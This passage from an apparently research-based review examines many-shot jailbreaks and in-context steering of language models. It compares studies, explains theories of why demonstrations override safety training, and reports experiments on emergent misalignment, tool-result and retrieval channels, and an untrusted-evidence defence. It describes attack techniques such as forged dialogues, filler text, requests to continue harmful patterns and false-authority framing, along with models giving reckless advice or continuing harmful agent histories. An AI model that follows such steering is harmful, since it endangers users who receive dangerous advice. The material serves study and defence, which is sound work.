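| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.0 | 4.0 | 78.0 |

The column for 256 demonstrations allows a rough comparison with the earlier study. Those prompts had about 64,000 tokens. Anil and colleagues used slightly longer prompts and got harmful replies from Claude 2.0 in 39 to 73% of cases, while none of the six newer models gave them in more than 10%. The newer models may have had better training, and Kim and colleagues mention that Meta reported training Llama 3.1 against this attack. But Kim and colleagues took their demonstrations from public datasets, which developers may have used in safety training, whereas the earlier team generated new ones. The two studies also used different final requests and a different judge.

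On Claude 2.0 the rate climbed gradually, but Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B went from almost complete refusal to almost complete compliance in the last doubling, to 512 demonstrations, as the prompt reached the end of the 128,000-token range. A general loss of reliability at extreme lengths could produce such a jump. This is harder to rule out because Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o mainly whether the model had accepted or rejected the request, so a confused answer that contained no refusal might have counted as a success. GPT-4o had been 96% accurate on a sample of harmful questions and answers, but the sample apparently didn't include replies to very long prompts.

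The effect of model size was also mixed. The largest of the three Llama models was by far the most susceptible, consistent with the Claude results, but in the Qwen family the smallest model was the most susceptible and the largest was barely affected.

To test length directly, Kim and colleagues varied the length of the demonstrations, this time under one of the hostile instructions. With 128 demonstrations, the attack on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 92% of the time when each was about 1,000 tokens long, but only 4% of the time when each was about 250 tokens long. With 512 of the shorter demonstrations, the success rate rose to 87%. For this model, the total length of the prompt predicted success much better than the number of demonstrations did.

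Kim and colleagues also claim that the content of the examples hardly matters, since harmless questions and answers, essays or even meaningless filler text could work as well as harmful demonstrations. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) similarly reports that adding harmless text raised the success rate of attacks on various models. But Kim and colleagues ran their comparisons with a hostile instruction at the top, so filler might make such an instruction more effective but be unable to override safety training by itself.

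The detailed results also contradict the claim for the longest prompts. With 512 examples, the attack on Llama 3.1 70B succeeded 85% of the time when the examples were harmful and 33% when they were harmless. The figures were 87% and 71% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 14% and 4% for Qwen2.5 14B. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 512 varied harmful examples succeeded 31% of the time, while repeating one harmful example to the same length succeeded less than 1% of the time. Length seems to have mattered a great deal in these tests, but content still made a large difference on several models when the window was full.

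In shorter prompts, adding examples sometimes weakened the attack. Under the most aggressive instruction, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 28% of the requests with no examples, 93% with two, and none with 16 or more. The added text may have reduced the influence of the attacker's instruction. The model's training against long series of harmful examples may also have taken effect once the series became recognisable.

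Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for varied topics either. They attribute the difference to how the two groups obtained their examples. The experiments also tested different things, since Anil and colleagues withheld the topic of the final request, while Kim and colleagues used a mixed set of final requests. Topic did matter in some of the later results. With the context window full, demonstrations about crime succeeded 100% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 43% for demonstrations about discrimination, the lowest of six topics. Discrimination was also the narrow topic that failed to transfer to deception on Claude 2.0, so that failure may reflect the choice of topic as well as the narrowness of the examples.

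The later study also weakens the case for using the power law to predict how long a prompt an attack needs, which Anil and colleagues hoped researchers could do. On Llama 3.1 8B, the NLL of harmful replies fell steadily as Kim and colleagues added demonstrations, while the success rate stayed near zero over most of the range. A model can learn the vocabulary, layout and length of the replies it has seen, which makes a similar reply more probable, and still begin its own answer with a refusal. A falling NLL is a reason to test longer prompts, but it doesn't guarantee that any will work.

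### Models of 2025 and 2026

It is unclear how susceptible current models are. The measurements described here include no models released after 2024, and even among the models tested, results for the same prompt design ranged from 0 to 92%. A rate measured on Claude 2.0 or Llama 3.1 is therefore a poor predictor of the rate for a model two or three generations later.

Recent models are much stronger, and if stronger models learn faster from examples, it could take fewer demonstrations to override their safety training. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as substantially better than Claude Opus 4.8 "across the board", and its evaluations include work with long inputs. But developers have had years to prepare. Anil and colleagues briefed other AI companies before publishing, and Anthropic had already put some countermeasures in place.

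Outside researchers also have trouble testing a commercial model separately from its safety filters. Kim and colleagues left out most models available only through a company's interface because built-in filters prevented direct analysis. They included Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google lets developers switch its filters off. If a many-shot prompt fails against a service with filters, the model may have refused it, or a filter may have blocked a prompt that the model would have followed.

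## Why examples can outweigh instructions

Eight French exchanges can change the help desk's next answer even though the English-only rule is still in the prompt, and hundreds of harmful exchanges can sometimes override safety training. Researchers explain this in three ways: some treat the model as inferring what kind of speaker produced the text it is continuing, some look for the parts of the network that copy patterns, and others compare reading examples to a short round of training. These explanations can be true together, since copying patterns might be how a model makes the inference. But they lead to different predictions about what safety training can achieve and how many more examples an attacker needs after it.

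### Inferring the speaker

A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, and it predicts the next word better if it can tell which kind wrote the text so far. On this view, the examples in a prompt are evidence about what kind of writer produced it.

Suppose the help desk's model could be continuing the words of either a speaker who follows the English-only rule or one who answers in the customer's language. The system prompt sets the starting odds at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rule-follower, and each French exchange halves those odds. After n French exchanges, they are 1,000/2ⁿ to 1. For simplicity, the table uses the probability of the second speaker as the probability of a French reply. Its last column gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of that reply.

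| French exchanges | Odds for the rule-follower | Probability of a French reply | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 31 to 1 | 3.1% | 3.5 |
| 10 | about even | 51% | 0.68 |
| 20 | about 1 to 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

If the odds start at 1,000,000 to 1 instead, about 20 exchanges make them even. An attacker therefore needs only about ten more exchanges to overcome a rule that is a thousand times stronger.

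Anil and colleagues found some evidence in a model's internal representations that models work out who is speaking. They replaced the "user" and "assistant" labels in a conversation with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange", and had the assistant speak first. The model's representations of the two words were reversed at first, but came to match those of the real labels as the conversation went on. This shows that a model can learn a speaker's role from context, but not that it weighs whether the speaker is a rule-follower or a rule-breaker.

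### Why halving the odds does not give a power law

In the power laws that Anil and colleagues measured, quadrupling the number of demonstrations always divides the NLL by the same factor, if the floor is zero. In the odds example, by contrast, going from 5 to 20 exchanges divides the NLL by more than 3,000, and going from 10 to 40 divides it by hundreds of millions. Each exchange at first lowers the NLL by about 0.69, then halves it once the odds have reversed.

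At least two things could explain this gap. Later examples might add less evidence than earlier ones because they mostly repeat what the prompt has already established. The measured curves are also averages over many requests, and an average of fast and slow exponential curves can look like a power law.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, took another route and derived a rival formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. For two competing behaviours, the expected probability of the next example after n demonstrations is

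p(n) = (ρ₁P₁^(kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(kn+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^(kn) + ρ₂P₂^(kn))

Here ρ₁ is the prior, or starting probability, of the demonstrated behaviour, and P₁ is the probability of such an example under that behaviour. For the alternative behaviour, these quantities are ρ₂ and P₂. The constant k measures how efficiently the model learns from each example.

The odds example needs something like k. If one speaker answers in French 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time, a single French exchange should shift the odds by a factor of 99, and two would overturn odds of 1,000 to 1. For an exchange to only halve the odds, k must be about 0.15. Arora and colleagues estimate k from the same curve the formula is meant to explain, so a good fit doesn't explain why models learn so much more slowly than an ideal reasoner would.

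They compared their formula with three others, including the power law and the bounded power law from Anil and colleagues. They used small models that they had trained on artificial text, and seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the mean probability:

| Formula | Artificial text, all points | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Gemma and Llama |
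|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 2.7 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power law | 2.7 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic curve | 2.7 | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| Bayesian | 2.8 | 4.9 | 16.3 |

In the artificial setting, the Bayesian formula was best at predicting results for long prompts from results for short ones. On the Gemma and Llama models, most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues also measured errors in the probabilities, whereas Anil and colleagues fitted their power law to the NLL, which is much more sensitive to very small probabilities. This comparison is therefore not enough to tell which formula is right for rare harmful replies. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference, but they do not claim to have proved that models work this way.

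### Whether a long enough prompt can elicit anything

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned the inference account into a theorem. They write the model's distribution over text as a mixture

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the starting weight of the ill-behaved component. A scoring function rates every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem rests on three assumptions:

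- α is greater than zero, so training has not removed the behaviour completely.
- Each further sentence drawn from P₋ adds, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence β in favour of P₋, however long the prompt already is.
- The average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

Under these assumptions, there is a prompt that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

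(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With the help desk's numbers, α is about 1/1,000 and β is log 2. If each exchange counts as one sentence and ε is 0.01, the formula gives about 19 exchanges.

Any distribution can be written as a mixture, so the argument depends mainly on the second assumption. If each sentence provides less evidence as the prompt grows, the required length can be much greater. The prompt must also fit in the context window, and the attacker needs text typical of P₋, a distribution that nobody can extract from a real model. The guarantee covers only the next sentence, so a model that began to comply and then stopped would still satisfy it.

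Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, with a copy fine-tuned to behave badly standing in for P₋. The trait they tested was agreeableness, which is far milder than willingness to help with a crime. About three sentences of the copy's text overturned the chat model's behaviour, and a default instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Across the traits and Llama models they examined, they estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30, which puts the starting weight of the bad component below one in 60 million. But they estimated β at 5 to 20, and even at 5 a single sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by about 150.

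The theorem also extends to real conversations, in which the model writes its own replies. A refusal is evidence that the well-behaved speaker is writing, so the attacker has to add more text to offset it. Forged dialogues may be effective partly because the attacker writes both sides of the conversation and never has to include a refusal.

### Circuits that copy

The inference account treats the model as a black box. Other researchers study its attention heads, components that assign a weight to each earlier token and copy information from the tokens with the highest weights. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. For example, if a French conversation mentions "Madame Dupont" and later reaches the word "Madame" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dupont" next.

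1. In an earlier layer, another head has copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dupont" also records that the word before it was "Madame".
2. At the second "Madame", the induction head looks for positions that record "Madame" as the previous word, and finds "Dupont".
3. It copies "Dupont" forward, which makes that word more likely to come next.

Exact copying can't explain the ninth French answer, which needs new words. To help produce it, an attention head would have to match a more abstract pattern, such as French questions being followed by French answers.

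In an appendix, Anil and colleagues describe a simplified model of this process. Early layers gather information about each exchange at its last token. One attention head then averages this information over all the exchanges, and later layers use the average to answer the final question. With few exchanges, the average depends heavily on which ones happen to be in the prompt. Its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a first approximation, which leaves an effect proportional to the square of the error, or 1/n. The expected success rate is then roughly

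limit + c/n

for some constant c, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

In their second mechanism, the head also gives some attention to the marker at the start of every prompt. If the marker gets as much weight as one exchange, its share with n exchanges is 1/(n + 1), which is a half with one exchange, a tenth with nine and a hundredth with 99. As this share shrinks, the influence of the examples approaches its maximum, and the remaining gap again shrinks at a rate of about 1/n.

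Simple copying and averaging can therefore produce a power law, unlike the odds example. But both mechanisms give an exponent of exactly 1, while the measured exponents varied with model size. Anil and colleagues did not test whether either mechanism operates in a real model. The limit in their formula also need not be high. If the later layers still produced a refusal when given the average of infinitely many harmful exchanges, adding more exchanges would not help the attacker.

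### What happens inside a model given false examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked for copying heads in models given wrong labels. They used 14 text classification datasets and prompts with up to 40 demonstrations, swapping the labels consistently within each prompt. As the number of demonstrations grew, GPT-J increasingly chose the wrong label that matched the swap, which suggests that it was copying a pattern rather than just getting confused.

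To see when this happened, the researchers converted the model's internal state after each layer directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. In the early layers, correct and incorrect demonstrations led to similar accuracy. For GPT-J, the accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. Accuracy with incorrect demonstrations then fell, so switching off everything after layer 16 raised it from 37.4% to 47.7%. Switching off only the attention heads in those late layers worked almost as well, while switching off the MLPs, the other main components, made little difference.

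Halawi and colleagues then picked the five heads, about 1% of the total, that attended most to the labels of earlier examples from the same category as the new text. They identified these heads on a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. Removing them reduced the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect demonstrations by an average of 38.9% over the 14 real datasets, with little effect on accuracy when the demonstrations were correct. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap.

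This is stronger evidence than a good curve fit, because the researchers changed part of the mechanism and the behaviour changed. It also fits the idea that a model can represent the right answer and still give the wrong one. However, about 61% of the gap remained, and the result for late heads did not hold in every model. In GPT-NeoX, switching them off slightly lowered accuracy when the examples had wrong labels, from 45.2% to 44.4%. All the main tests involved classification, so it is unclear whether similar heads help override a refusal or a rule about language.

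### Examples as a training step

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. A small calculation shows how attention could do something similar without changing any stored weights. Suppose each example pairs a list of numbers xᵢ with a target yᵢ, and a simple predictor multiplies its input by weights w that start at zero. After one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, its prediction for a new input x is

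η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

A simple attention head can compute the same sum. It compares the new input x with each earlier input xᵢ, weights that earlier input's target by the result, xᵢ · x, and adds up the weighted targets. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) used this correspondence to argue that models can learn from a prompt by gradient descent.

The match is exact only for linear attention. Ordinary attention uses a function called softmax, which makes the attention weights positive and makes them add up to one. The match also shows what a network could do with suitable parameters, but training on ordinary language may not produce them. Arora and colleagues point out that the evidence for gradient descent comes from models trained from scratch on artificial data, and that other studies of this kind found different learning methods depending on the task, model size and stage of training.

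Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, applied the idea to many-shot attacks and based a defence called SafeEnd on it. They tracked the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of a fixed harmful request. As they increased the number of harmful demonstrations from one to 16, the state moved step by step from the harmful region to the harmless one on a two-dimensional map of requests. They interpret this shift as temporary fine-tuning on the attacker's examples.

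The drift is informative, but their mathematical argument is weaker than they claim. One equation rewrites the effect of each token as a change to the weights of an MLP. This can be done for any text, so it can't show that harmful examples act like training on harmful answers. Another equation defines the model's state after reading the examples as its state after a gradient step, which assumes the equivalence they set out to prove. That equation also averages over the examples, so 16 identical examples would move the state no further than one would, unless the step size grew with the number of examples.

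A move into the harmless region doesn't guarantee compliance either. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, which used different prompts, Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing after far more than 16 harmful demonstrations.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a more direct test of the inference account. Its experiments combine examples with activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to a model's internal state while it runs. The theory treats examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior, so it predicts an S-shaped curve that shifts as the steering gets stronger. The experiments found this pattern in five areas of "persona" behaviour. This test is more demanding than fitting a curve afterwards because it changes the supposed prior separately from the examples. But the result doesn't rule out the drift that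 Chen and colleagues describe, because the effects could add up in the same way if examples and steering simply push the internal state in the same direction. Removing copying heads during a many-shot attack would help to separate the accounts, but none of these studies did that.

### Whether safety training removes the effect or delays it

If models infer from the examples what kind of speaker they are imitating, safety training that only lowers the prior probability of a harmful speaker will delay the examples' effect. Arora and colleagues found signs of this when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. The trained version had lower priors for harmful behaviour, but with enough examples the estimated probability of that behaviour still rose close to its maximum. However, they measured the probability of prewritten replies, and Kim and colleagues found that such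 probabilities can rise in the same model while it keeps refusing.

Training may also change how much each example counts. In tests by Wolf and colleagues, β was about five times larger for the safety-trained Llama 2 than for the version without that training. They conjecture that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that it takes fewer sentences to bring it back. Arora and colleagues also found that one common training method, which teaches a model to prefer some outputs over others, changed more than just the priors in their small artificial models.

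On the copying account, whether training removes the effect depends on which parts of the network it changes. The effect should persist if the copying heads and the layers that use their output stay the same. Halawi and colleagues found the same loss of accuracy in the later layers of three instruction-trained models, though instruction training is not the same as training to refuse. If training changes how the later layers respond to the copied pattern, it could lower the limit and stop the attack at any length. This may be difficult because the same circuits may support useful learning from examples.

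If examples act like training steps, safety training gives the model a safer starting point, and enough harmful examples could move it back. This again implies that safety training only delays harmful behavior, unless it also reduces how far each example moves the model.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training raised the starting NLL of harmful replies but did not lower the exponent. All three accounts are consistent with this finding, but they can differ on how many more examples are needed after such training. In the odds example, doubling the starting NLL roughly doubles the number of examples needed, from 10 to 20. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, it quadruples the number. Researchers could test these predictions by comparing versions of one model that differ only in the amount of safety training.

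Even such a test might not distinguish a very long delay from complete removal, because the context window limits how many examples fit. If a model's window is fixed, a long enough delay might be sufficient protection. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the examples with another jailbreak can lower the starting NLL again, so the attacker needs a shorter prompt.

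## The same bad advice shown as examples or as documents

In a many-shot prompt, the assistant appears to have already complied with many harmful requests. The model sees both harmful text and behaviour it could continue, so many-shot experiments can't show which of the two matters. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated them by giving models the same bad advice either as worked examples or as documents to consult.

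### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

The study concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model learns bad behaviour on one narrow subject and then behaves badly on unrelated ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues discovered it by fine-tuning a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in its training examples. Afonin and colleagues later found that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without changing the weights, which is called in-context emergent misalignment. Unlike in a many-shot jailbreak, the final question can be harmless, and the failure is a reckless or hostile answer to it.

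Liu and colleagues took risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports from published datasets. For each subject, they drew ten separate sets of eight items and turned each set into two prompts. The demonstration prompt gives each item's original question and bad answer under prompt and response headings, then ends with an empty response for the model to fill in. The document prompt presents the same eight answers, word for word and in the same order, as excerpts to consult, without the questions.

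Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 64 test questions for each prompt. The questions covered wishes, philosophy and creative writing, as well as quick money and physical risk. This produced 640 answers for each subject and form.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Incoherent answers still counted toward the total number of answers, so a prompt could not get a higher misalignment rate by producing more nonsense. Two people also rated 320 answers without knowing which prompt had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. Measured against these ratings, Claude found 85% of the misaligned answers, and 93% of the answers it flagged were misaligned.

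### A gap of about 30 points

After demonstrations of bad advice, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned for finance and 32.3% for sports. After documents containing the same advice, the rates were 0.6% and 0.8%, or four and five answers out of 640. The gaps are 30.0 and 31.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 10 or 11 points. They were nearly the same in the human ratings.

The gap was positive for all ten sets of advice in both subjects, ranging from 11 to 41 points in finance and from 20 to 44 in sports. If the form of the prompt made no difference, each gap would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and the chance of all ten having the same sign would be 2 in 1,024.

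One test question asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad. When the bad advice was presented as examples, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. When the same advice was presented as documents, Gemini described the feeling as normal and suggested learning a few basic phrases.

Some of the 64 questions were close to the subjects of the bad advice, so Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis without any that touched on money, physical risk, health, illegality or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35, the rates in finance were 28.6% with demonstrations and 1.1% with documents, and in sports they were 31.4% and 1.4%. The effect was uneven across questions, with demonstrations doing worse than documents on only 21 of the 35 in finance and 22 in sports.

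The team also tried 35 new questions with four prompt layouts. With demonstrations, 53 to 68% of answers were misaligned. These rates are higher partly because the questions came from a collection designed to bring out bad traits. With documents, no answers were misaligned in seven of the eight combinations of layout and subject. The exception was sports advice laid out as a plain transcript, where 11.4% were misaligned, perhaps because excerpts in that layout still look like a conversation to continue.

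The subject matters too. In an earlier test with a single set of examples, bad medical advice led to misaligned answers only 4.7% of the time, and the team left it out of the main experiment. Demonstrations of common false beliefs gave a gap of 16.4 points. The 30-point gap therefore comes from two subjects that work well, and other kinds of bad advice may have much less effect.

Adding more examples did not raise the rate. In finance, the rate among coherent answers was about 40% with two, four or eight examples, then fell to 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as Gemini refused more often. This is the opposite of the steady rise on Claude 2.0 and closer to how Llama 3.1 8B behaved in the tests by Kim and colleagues. The team used only one collection of examples for this test, so the later ones may have been less effective.

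### What makes the model continue

The two prompts differ in several ways at once. The documents have a heading, lack the questions and don't end with an empty response. Liu and colleagues therefore presented one set of financial advice in eight ways and collected 128 answers for each:

| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, ending with an empty response | 37.5 |
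| Documents to consult | 0.0 |
| Documents without the heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of the assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue the pattern | 52.3 |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label presented the pairs as mistakes or as someone else's cases. This is evidence against the simplest copying account, because an attention head that matches questions with answers would find the same pattern with or without the labels. The result fits better with the idea that a model infers who is speaking, since advice quoted from someone else is poor evidence of how the assistant behaves.

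Even the log of the assistant's answers had little effect without a request to continue. The ordinary demonstrations may have worked so much better because they end with an empty response, but none of the eight versions changes only that feature.

Ordinary instruction following predicts the results in the last two rows, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A request to continue a pattern is an instruction, and a model that obeys it will give reckless advice if the pattern is reckless. In a related test, a description of a badly behaved persona, without any examples, led to misaligned answers 68.8% of the time in finance. The 37.5% in the first row is stronger evidence that examples can steer a model, because nobody asked Gemini to imitate anything.

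A further test replaced the harmful documents with safe ones. Liu and colleagues rewrote each safe document to within two words of the harmful one's length, because a difference in length could distort the comparison. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), for example, a few good training examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in response length. Liu and colleagues found that misalignment depended on both the harmful content and a request to continue it. With the request, harmful documents led to misaligned answers 54.3% of the time in both subjects, and safe ones never did. Without it, harmful documents led to misaligned answers 0% of the time in finance and 1.4% in sports.

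### Real assistant messages and tool results

The demonstrations so far were ordinary text with headings. The same advice can also arrive in messages with a role of their own, as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a tool. Liu and colleagues built real message histories of both kinds, with and without a final request to continue the pattern, and tested them on the 35 new questions. Grok 4.1, a model from xAI, took part as well. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

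| Model and subject | Assistant, no request | Assistant, request | Tool, no request | Tool, request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

To measure the effect of the role, the researchers subtracted one increase from the other:

Γ = (assistant with request − assistant without) − (tool with request − tool without)

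If Γ is zero, the request has the same effect in both roles. Gemini's Γ was 2.9 points in finance and 0.0 in sports, so the model continued the pattern whichever role the advice came from. Grok's Γ was 34.3 points in finance and 17.1 in sports, because the model almost always ignored the request when the advice was in tool results. The Grok result is less certain, though, because the questions fall into only seven groups and neither of its values was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

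Claude also missed many failures in this experiment. A human rater found misalignment in all 11 sampled Gemini answers that followed a request, but Claude had flagged only two of them, so the true rates for Gemini may be well above 50%. The rater agreed with Claude that none of the five sampled Grok answers after tool results were misaligned.

The columns without a request most closely match the help desk with its eight French exchanges. Real assistant messages alone steered Gemini at most 4.8% of the time, while demonstrations written as text steered it more than half the time on the same questions. The French exchanges might still work, since a language may be as easy to copy as the insults were for Claude 2.0.

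### Retrieved pages

To test retrieval, Liu and colleagues built a collection with equal numbers of harmful and safe documents. They then had Gemini answer 24 questions on each subject with eight retrieved documents in the prompt. On average, 26% of the retrieved finance documents and 46% of the sports documents were harmful.

On questions about the same subject as the advice, 1.0% of Gemini's finance answers and 2.6% of its sports answers were unsafe when the prompt presented these documents as evidence. The rates were 18.8% and 54.5% when the prompt included a request to follow the behaviour in the documents. On the 64 general questions, 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned when the finance documents came with a request to continue, and none were misaligned without the request. This difference was not statistically significant after correction.

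Calling documents evidence in a prompt doesn't necessarily make them safe. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that web pages can make a model's answers more harmful than they would be without the pages, even when the pages discourage the harmful behaviour. This is probably because a page about a dangerous topic brings up related knowledge already stored in the model. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from the page, and masking the topic's key words restored refusals. The study measured the harmfulness of answers about the page's topic, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly looked for bad behaviour spreading to harmless questions.

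### A system message that marks text as untrusted

Liu and colleagues also tested a defence on Gemini. They put harmful advice in a user message along with a request to continue the pattern, either directly or with a false claim of authority. They then sent exactly the same user message again, preceded by a system message that marked the block of text as untrusted evidence. Each rate is based on 105 answers:

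| Attack | Subject | No system message (%) | With system message (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Finance | 53.3 | 0.0 |
| Direct request | Sports | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| False authority | Finance | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| False authority | Sports | 56.2 | 0.0 |

With no failures in 105 answers, the true rate for each attack is probably below about 3.5%. A human rater judged none of the 12 sampled answers with the system message to be misaligned, and 14 of the 16 without it. In a separate check, Gemini could still use the marked text. It correctly extracted a code that appeared only in the untrusted block in all 64 attempts under each version of the defence. Without the system message, one attack that tried to suppress the code reduced the number of correct extractions to 15 out of 64.

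The defence labels the text as evidence and puts that label in a message with higher authority than the user's. It therefore depends partly on developers having trained the model to rank sources. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes had more effect, or whether the defence would stop an attacker who changed tactics after a failed attempt. Liu and colleagues call the false-authority attack "adaptive", but they fixed its wording in advance and did not optimise it against the defence.

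### Models that showed no gap

Most of these results come from Gemini. Other models reacted less or not at all to plain demonstrations:

- Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points with financial advice and 12.5 with false beliefs.
- Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a gap of 6.2 points with false beliefs and almost none with financial advice.
- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 had no misaligned answers with either form.
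- Open Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 72 billion weights showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 demonstrations. Most of them refused or became incoherent.

The zeros for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 come from a screening test with 32 answers per condition. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of giving none in 32, so the test could easily have missed a weak effect.

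*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) gives a stronger reason not to treat these models as immune. It uses 100 scenarios in which an agent has already taken three harmful actions, such as buying a leaked exam and studying from it. The model then chooses one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. With a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never chose an unsafe step. When an added sentence in the system prompt asked for behaviour consistent with the history, they chose an unsafe step 96% and 91% of the time, respectively. With the same added sentence but three safe earlier actions, all 17 models chose an unsafe step 8% of the time or less, so here too the effect required both a bad history and a cue to continue it.

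Smaller models from the same companies were far more resistant. GPT-5.4 nano chose an unsafe step in only 7% of the scenarios and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14%. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that stronger models are better at following demonstrations of any kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose an unsafe step 76% of the time even with the neutral prompt, although the rate fell to 47% when the order of the options changed.

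These choices continue the same misconduct, so they are not emergent misalignment. The request to be consistent also came from the system prompt, which models learn to obey more than they obey a user. The exact rates are uncertain because each scenario ran only once per condition, and Opus 4.7 fell from 91% to about 70% in a second run with apparently the same set-up. The effect would still be large at the lower rate.

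Repeating any of this work on the same models may be difficult. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026, and in March redirected the previous preview's name to it. In October it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who reruns an old script may therefore test a different model without noticing. Liu and colleagues saved the original answers and the dates of access, so others can check their scoring but not whether a newer model behaves the same way.

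### Prompts that mix examples, pages and chat history

An assistant may receive examples from the developer, pages from a search and a long record of its own replies in one prompt. If the application joins them into a single block of text, it removes the labels that distinguish examples of behaviour from information. Keeping tool results in tool messages preserves this distinction, which Grok used, though it would have helped little with Gemini once the prompt included a request to continue.

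Developers can't make examples safe by relabelling them as evidence, because examples are useful only if the model continues their pattern. So someone has to check their content before they enter the prompt. A web page needs a clear label in addition to any checks, since nobody can check every page and its author may ask the model to continue the pattern.

Chat history is harder to classify because it both records earlier turns and gives the model a pattern to copy. *When History Lies* (2026) gives the example of an airline assistant whose history contains a failed tool call with a misspelled argument name. The current instructions contain the correct name, but the model may copy the old mistake. The study compares pairs of prompts that have the same policy, tools and latest request but different histories. If a model succeeds with a reliable history and fails with a misleading one, it must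 have been able to do the task.

A model's ordinary replies can also affect its later results, even without an attacker. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral text and found that later results changed, even when the replacement was as long as the original. The direction and size of the change varied by model and task. On a set of reasoning tasks, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found 34 cases in which a model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and five in which it succeeded only with them.

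An application could drop some old replies and keep the user's messages, but a later question such as "why did you recommend the second one?" would then make no sense. Liu and colleagues tested examples, tool results and retrieved pages in separate experiments, so it is unclear how a model would respond to a prompt with safe developer examples but unsafe pages or chat history.

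## Defences against steering by examples

Anil and colleagues tested whether more safety training protects a model against a long series of bad examples. They trained their models first on ordinary data and then on the attack itself, and tracked the power law throughout. Both kinds of training made harmful replies less likely at the start of the series, but further examples still raised their probability about as fast as they had before the training.

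### Training that delays the attack

Developers usually train an assistant in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and learns from the scores another model gives them. Both stages raised the intercept without lowering the exponent. Anil and colleagues also checked whether the rise during reinforcement learning came mainly from a change in the model's general confidence in its answers, and found that it did not.

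They then fine-tuned a model on harmless answers to many-shot attacks with up to ten demonstrations and tested it on attacks with up to 30. Harmful replies again became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on such attacks had the same result in a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, even when attacks made up half of the training prompts. Neither method noticeably raised K, the floor.

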